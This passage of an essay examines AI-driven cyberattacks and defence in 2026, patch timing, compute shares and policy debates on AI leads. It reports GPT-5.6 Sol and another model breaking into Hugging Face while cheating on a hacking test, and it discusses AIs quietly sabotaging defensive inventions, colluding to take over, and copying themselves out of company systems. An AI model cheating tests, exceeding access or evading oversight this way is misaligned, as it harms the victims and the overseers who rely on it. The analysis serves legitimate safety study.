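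Some of the work went beyond fixing individual flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. A computer can check the proofs. Claude had to fix flaws in some libraries before it could prove anything about them. Proofs like these used to take a huge amount of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

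Each proof covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. The 123 libraries are also a tiny share of the software in use.

Within those limits, a proof remains useful after attackers catch up, unless someone changes the code. Clinton, like Buterin, expects defenders to have a permanent advantage once developers routinely use AI to check their software before releasing it. The proofs are an early step towards that, but developers had protected very little software this way by the time open-weight models caught up.

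### Why protection came later than the fixes

A fix protects only the people who have installed it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains why getting fixes installed takes time. Developers have to test a fix in case it breaks something else, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did when it disrupted airports around the world in 2024. The people who run the affected systems then have to test the fix again and find a time when they can interrupt the service. In June 2026, AI was much better at finding flaws than at speeding up testing and installation.

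Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the old version is weak, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix in more danger than before. Because some users are slow to update, Mozilla usually keeps its detailed reports private for several months after a fix. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can read the corrected code, sometimes before the update reaches any users.

Using this interval for an attack once required rare expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had largely removed that requirement, and open-weight models soon did the same. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. It successfully attacked all six before the fixes reached users, using about $1,000 of computing power for each. Including preparations, the researchers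 spent more than $100,000 on Firefox. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

Each attempt took two days at most. If a fix becomes public a week before the update that contains it, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days left to use it. Releasing the update after three and a half days cuts that to a day and a half, and releasing it within two days leaves no time. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may not be fast enough. They also advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

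Faster releases would hardly help a hospital that takes another month to install each update, because they would take only three and a half days off the roughly five weeks an attacker would have. Ee and Kraprayoon are most worried about organisations such as hospitals, ports and water companies, which have old systems and few security staff and can seldom interrupt their work.

Glasswing did little for them directly, since its first members were mostly large American companies. Ee and Kraprayoon wanted governments to decide which defenders needed help first, pay for tools that fit their systems, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital equipment, which its developers test on digital copies of hospitals to avoid harming patients. Such work could easily take longer than the buffer. Anthropic had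 warned at the start that "the work of defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years", in a statement that Runtime's *Anthropic* quotes.

### The attacks of 2026

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. They were the most capable attackers of the year, and their attack didn't depend on the release of open-weight models. They used at least three previously unknown flaws, so three months of intensive searching by defenders had still left enough flaws for a leading model to find a way in.

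Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself. According to Epoch AI, no open-weight model at the time matched the attackers' hacking skills, so the defender's AI was probably some months behind. The case shows that a victim may turn to a weaker model if that is what it can get and run. It is poor evidence of how well such a defence would work against a determined enemy, because the attacking agents were trying to get test answers, not to do damage.

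In October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". The flaws included one in GitLab, a service that many companies use to manage their code, and one nicknamed PHP2Shell. Reports of break-ins increased too. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who help companies after an attack were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert gives that case little weight because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could hack.

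The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the clearest official assessment on November 24. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

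The rise began just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the idea that the head start had ended. But attackers with resold access to closed models did not need GLM-5.3, and many others may not have needed such a strong model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal groups are rarely held up by a single difficult task, and would gain more from a fairly good model that helps with everything and that they can run privately, with no company able to monitor them. GLM-5.2 was available in June, so for ordinary crime the head start may have ended after two months, or may never have existed.

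### Coping, or too slow?

Lambert, who builds open models, takes the more optimistic view. In early October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and little had changed. After Black October he largely stood by this, though he said he was nervous about it. He saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Most of the trouble was still confined to companies with large digital products, and public infrastructure hadn't gone down.

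One weakness of the comparison with April is that defenders had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for nearly five months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Firefox's developers alone had fixed hundreds. If criminals had got the model in April, all of those flaws would still have been unfixed. A fairly calm September could therefore mean that the model was never so dangerous, or that the head start worked.

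GLM-5.3 also helped some defenders. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August. Developers whom Glasswing had left out could now run a similar search without asking permission, but they were starting on the same day as the attackers and had no time to fix anything first.

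People who think the response was too slow can point to the British agency's finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. If that is right, the victims could have protected themselves at any time since April, or years earlier, without advanced AI. The head start went mainly to the most skilled defenders, but attackers looked for the least prepared. Giving those victims more months might have changed little, because nothing was making them use the time.

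The same finding also supports Lambert, because attacks that ordinary precautions can stop fall far short of a weapon that settles a conflict. Even a poor defence leaves room for what Bernardi and colleagues call remedy, since companies can restore data, replace stolen money and reopen. On the evidence so far, defenders coped with the first wave, though narrowly and at a high cost. However, only about three months of attacks are on record, and a hostile state might save its best methods for a war.

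*AI Vulnerability Storm*, a briefing from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, expects Glasswing's disclosures to be the first of many waves, with more patches to install and less time to install them. Buffers can also overlap. By the time open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview, several stronger closed models existed. Each had started a new buffer while many organisations were still dealing with the first.

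On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay its newest model by six weeks to strengthen the safeguards against hacking, and Amodei said the delay might be longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is long enough to release several browser updates but too short to replace a hospital's old computers.

### What carries over to physical technologies

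People can also waste a buffer against a disease. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China, which kept Covid-19 under control within its borders for about two years. Its lockdowns gained far more time than Glasswing did, but its vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones, and too few old people took them. The most vulnerable people were still poorly protected when the government lifted its restrictions, and a wave of deaths followed.

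Computer chips are an intermediate case. Flaws in them are rare, but chips can stay in use for decades, and nobody can replace them all within months. Early warning still helps, because developers can often write software that works around a flaw.

Most physical defences take longer to deploy than software fixes. Mozilla can send the same fix to about 200 million Firefox users over the internet at almost no extra cost. But if fitting air filters everywhere takes three years, as in the invented virus example, a buffer of five to seven months covers less than a fifth of that time. AI also helps less with finding a remedy. Finding a software flaw usually shows the developer what to correct, but researchers who know how a virus works still have to develop a vaccine.

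In other ways, defenders against physical threats are better off. A hacker can start using a downloaded model the same day, while someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. That gives defenders extra time, which they can lengthen by checking who orders dangerous DNA, one of the measures on Toner's list. Their preparations, such as stockpiling masks, also don't help the attacker, whereas publishing a software fix can help hackers.

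The greatest difference is that Anthropic chose to share its model, whereas a leader that wanted to win a war with a new weapon would keep the AI that designed it secret, and defenders would get no early access. They could still act on forecasts. In this case, Ee and Kraprayoon had made a good one in May 2025, when they described a plan much like Glasswing and named some of the same partners. Anyone who started preparing then had eleven months more than those who waited for the announcement.

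## Would the defenders have AI they can trust and run at scale?

Defenders can use a rival AI against the leader only if its owner is still independent, the AI works for them, and they have enough computers to run it. In early 2026, no AI developer used more than a small part of the world's AI chips, but Chinese companies owned only about a fourteenth as much computing power as the five largest American owners. It is harder to say whether people could trust the second-best AI. In June, a government order showed how quickly they could lose an AI they relied on.

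### When the runner-up joins the leader

Buterin's case for defence depends on there being a second company whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo doubts that one would remain. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies and their AIs buy their competitors, partner with them, or drive them out of business with better products. That leaves one American and one Chinese centre of power. If they make a deal, they can cut out everyone else.

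Mergers can lengthen the lag without any change in the technology. Suppose one company is at the frontier and three others are one, three and six months behind. If the leader buys its two closest rivals, the best independent AI is six months behind instead of one. A government might want such mergers in a crisis, to pool chips and researchers. One commenter under Kokotajlo's post thinks an invasion of Taiwan could lead to them.

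The top companies are still rivals, but one of the weaker ones now supplies computing power to a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about half of xAI's computing power at the end of 2025. xAI chose to rent out computing power it could have used to catch up with Anthropic, but this is far from a merger, since xAI still trains its own models and is expanding its other data centre.

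Demski objects that Buterin's defensive technologies would come from AI. If the best AIs were all on the same side and one invention could stop them from taking over, they could fail to invent it or design a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models by similar methods on similar data.

Davidson thinks people might notice the sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the far more capable AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to.

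Kokotajlo doubts that such evidence would convince enough people. He argues that outside experts could easily list ways for OpenAI to guard against a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI isn't doing most of them, yet few people conclude it has bad intentions. An AI could likewise put a lot of visible effort into defence and neglect only the projects that would stop it. Finnveden replies that pressure would work if the whole company wanted those defences. Kokotajlo agrees but expects the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to suspect it.

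Davidson's test also works only for inventions that human experts can think of. It could reveal that an AI had neglected air filters, but not that the AI had withheld an invention no person would have imagined.

### What trust costs in months

Even a close rival can defend people only if its AI is trustworthy. Researchers call the extra work needed to make it trustworthy the alignment tax, and Kokotajlo expects this work to take more than three months. If a company is two months behind and the work takes four, its trustworthy AI will be six months behind, which is the lag he and Davidson disagreed about.

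Davidson thinks this lag is manageable, so he is more hopeful about a world in which only one company solves the problem. He also sees this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project, because if the merged project got its AI wrong, nobody would have a better one to turn to.

The careful company would also have to know that it had succeeded, and convince others. In *AI 2027*, the leading company wrongly believes it has made its AI trustworthy. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, suggests that being able to tell whether an AI is trustworthy matters more than being able to make one that is. Without such a test, a government choosing between two AIs might pick the deceptive one because it is slightly more capable.

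People may also distrust an AI because of who made it. Kokotajlo expects American leaders to reject a Chinese AI as an adviser, and thinks they would be right. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, raises a similar worry about everyday use in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He asks readers to imagine that models under the Chinese government's indirect control do 80 percent of the AI work in democracies and run commands on their servers.

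Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which is a problem for defenders who depend on them. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep its data private, and the developer can't switch the model off. But the hospital can't easily tell whether someone trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances.

Safety tests so far provide little evidence about that danger. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The result shows that R1 is easy to misuse, but defenders also need to know whether the model would work against its own user, which the test did not measure.

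### Would the AIs side with one another?

If all the leading AIs are misaligned, a short lag between them may not help people. Finnveden expects such AIs to overthrow humanity together and split what they take. Another commenter, GideonF, thinks one of them might do better by siding with people. For example, if three AIs would otherwise share everything equally, people could offer one of them 80 percent instead of a third to help defeat the other two.

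Thane Ruthenis replies in the same discussion that people couldn't enforce such a deal. The AI could break the deal as soon as it no longer needed them, and if it gave them tools for checking its honesty, it could design those tools to fail.

Davidson thinks people would have some advantages as negotiators. They can use laws and courts to make binding commitments, while AIs that plan to seize power by lying and breaking the law have less reason to trust one another's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. A single AI could also expose the whole plot by reporting the others.

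How much people would have to offer depends on what the AI wants. Suppose a joint takeover has a 60 percent chance of success and would give the AI a third of the world's resources, while failure would give it nothing. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the gamble is worth 20 percent of everything to it, so people would have to guarantee it more than that. If 1 percent would satisfy it almost as well as a third, a guaranteed 1 percent is the better choice. Davidson points out that a few people might be able to make a small enough offer without asking the rest of humanity.

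Finnveden favours offering deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a large offer would work, he thinks the chance that people would make it credibly is less than 50 percent. He also expects the AIs to arrange for each to keep some power after a takeover, which would make promises less important. And if one AI accused another, the evidence might eventually become too complicated for people to judge.

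Davidson replied that some evidence would be simple, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. But he conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making deals, while people might not. Deals therefore look most useful early, when people can still check what the AIs tell them and still have something to offer that the AIs can't take.

### A tenth of the chips

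If two sides have equally good AI, the one that can run many more copies still has a large advantage. Suppose both want to search the software used by a country's hospitals, banks and power grid for security flaws. Each chip runs one AI agent, and the whole search would take one agent 30 million days. A side with 1.5 million chips finishes in 20 days, while a side with 150,000 needs 200. Having fewer chips delays the second side by 180 days, about as much as a six-month lag in AI would.

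The attacker may also need to search less of that software than the defenders do. If the attacker needs only the flaws in a tenth of it, 1.5 million chips are enough to finish the search in two days.

More chips speed up only the work that the agents can divide among themselves. If the defenders have 200 days of such work and 20 days of tests that must run one after another, ten times as many chips would cut the total from 220 days to 40. And if the countermeasure is an air filter that takes three years to install, more chips would make little difference after the design stage.

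Epoch AI measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the developers' figures below, which cover the computing power they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, provides the figures for Google and the Chinese companies, which cover only the computing power they own.

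| Company | Computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google as a whole (owned) | about 5 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| All Chinese companies together (owned) | about 1 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.0 million |
| SpaceX's AI laboratory | 0.6 million |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

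If the leader were a single company, the rest of the world would have far more computing power. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The owners of the rest could run open-weight models on a huge scale, although those models would be some months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies could cut them off, but only if they realised in time what was happening.

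If the United States were the leader, the balance would be very different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. At that ratio, a search that took the American companies 20 days would take the Chinese ones more than nine months. The gap may be widening. Anthropic cites an analysis that projected Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

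A side that has to rely on older chips could also be further behind in its capacity to run AI agents than in raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

A single company may not stay small compared with the rest of the world either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and the companies may not find enough money or chips. But if they found enough of both, other defenders could no longer count on having more computing power than the leader.

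### Who may use the strongest models

A defender may have the money and the computers to run a frontier model but not get permission to use it. In the spring of 2026, AI companies decided who got access. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. By the summer, the US government had taken over much of the decision about access.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic cut off access for all its customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive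 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same flaws. Alex Stamos, an outside expert who had reviewed Amazon's analysis of the model, agreed, finding no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

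On June 26, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all government-approved. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 came back the next day.

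Fable 5 had been gone for 19 days. Its users lost only a little ability, since they could still use models such as GPT-5.5, released in April. But they lost access within hours, and a hospital that depended on Fable 5 to fight off an attack would have had to switch models mid-attack.

The government kept its new influence after the ban ended. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models early, although a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that such secrecy invites abuse. For example, the government could give one political party early access before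 an election and refuse the other.

Foreign defenders have even less certainty. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear whether the framework let companies share their models with other governments. If it doesn't, an American ally could be only days behind one month and four to seven months behind the next, because it would have to rely on open-weight models.

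Even those models may not always be available. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes tighter government control over frontier models in both China and the United States, and Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models closed. To be sure of its defences, a country would need a copy of a good model, even one several months old, and enough of its own chips to run it.

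### Is a long lead safer than a short one?

Buterin wants leads to stay short, with AI spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, because nobody would be able to stop a single dominant AI that turned out to be misaligned. He would slow down the most advanced AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced chips, rather than have everyone go faster. The treaty would have to bind armed forces too, because he considers military projects the main source of risk.

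Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. It argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also thinks that a close race would push companies to release models without enough safety testing, and that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if it were well behind.

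A long lead does make it easier to be careful. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months making its AI trustworthy and still be a year ahead, while a country with a three-month lead that did the same would fall three months behind. But a long lead over China would not force anyone to spend the time on safety, and it would not stop American companies, which are often only weeks apart, from racing one another. Eighteen months would also be long enough for the leader to win in all three of the invented cases above, even against defenders who had prepared. Anthropic's proposal therefore requires a great deal of trust in whoever leads.

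Saxe argues for wide access to AI, at least for hacking. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers avoid closed models because the developers watch for abuse, so restrictions on those models mostly hurt defenders. Saxe would let most people use the strongest closed models, with monitoring, and wants American companies to release better open-weight models so that democracies don't come to depend on Chinese ones.

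He wrote in July that the predicted crisis had not arrived. Epoch AI later found some support in polls from June and September, which showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But such polls can miss attacks on companies, and British officials saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Wide access also helps only the defenders who use it.

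Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that one dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that hostility to open models could be dangerous. But he thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, so a balance between many powerful AIs would not be enough. He wants countries to regulate the development of advanced AI together, which would create a single authority only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

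Noah Weinberger, a politics student, answered that this would be hard, citing the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto decisions. Saxe also doubts that the two would cooperate, since they haven't managed to over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Buterin's treaty on chips would face the same obstacle.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a slightly weaker AI can defend against a stronger one, and whether people can trust the leader and its AI.

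| | People can trust the leader | People can't be sure of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **A slightly weaker AI can defend** | The length of the lead matters less | Keep leads short and spread AI widely (Buterin) |
| **A slightly weaker AI can't defend** | Give that leader a long lead (Anthropic) | Put the most powerful AI under joint control (Kokotajlo) |

Saxe's argument fits best in the top row, but it concerns criminals and foreign hackers more than the leader. It is also much weaker for biology, where defences take far longer to put in place. So it could make sense to give most people access to AI for computer security and very few people access to AI for designing biological viruses. But one general model may be good at both, so its developer would have to block the dangerous skill reliably, and nobody could do that for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.
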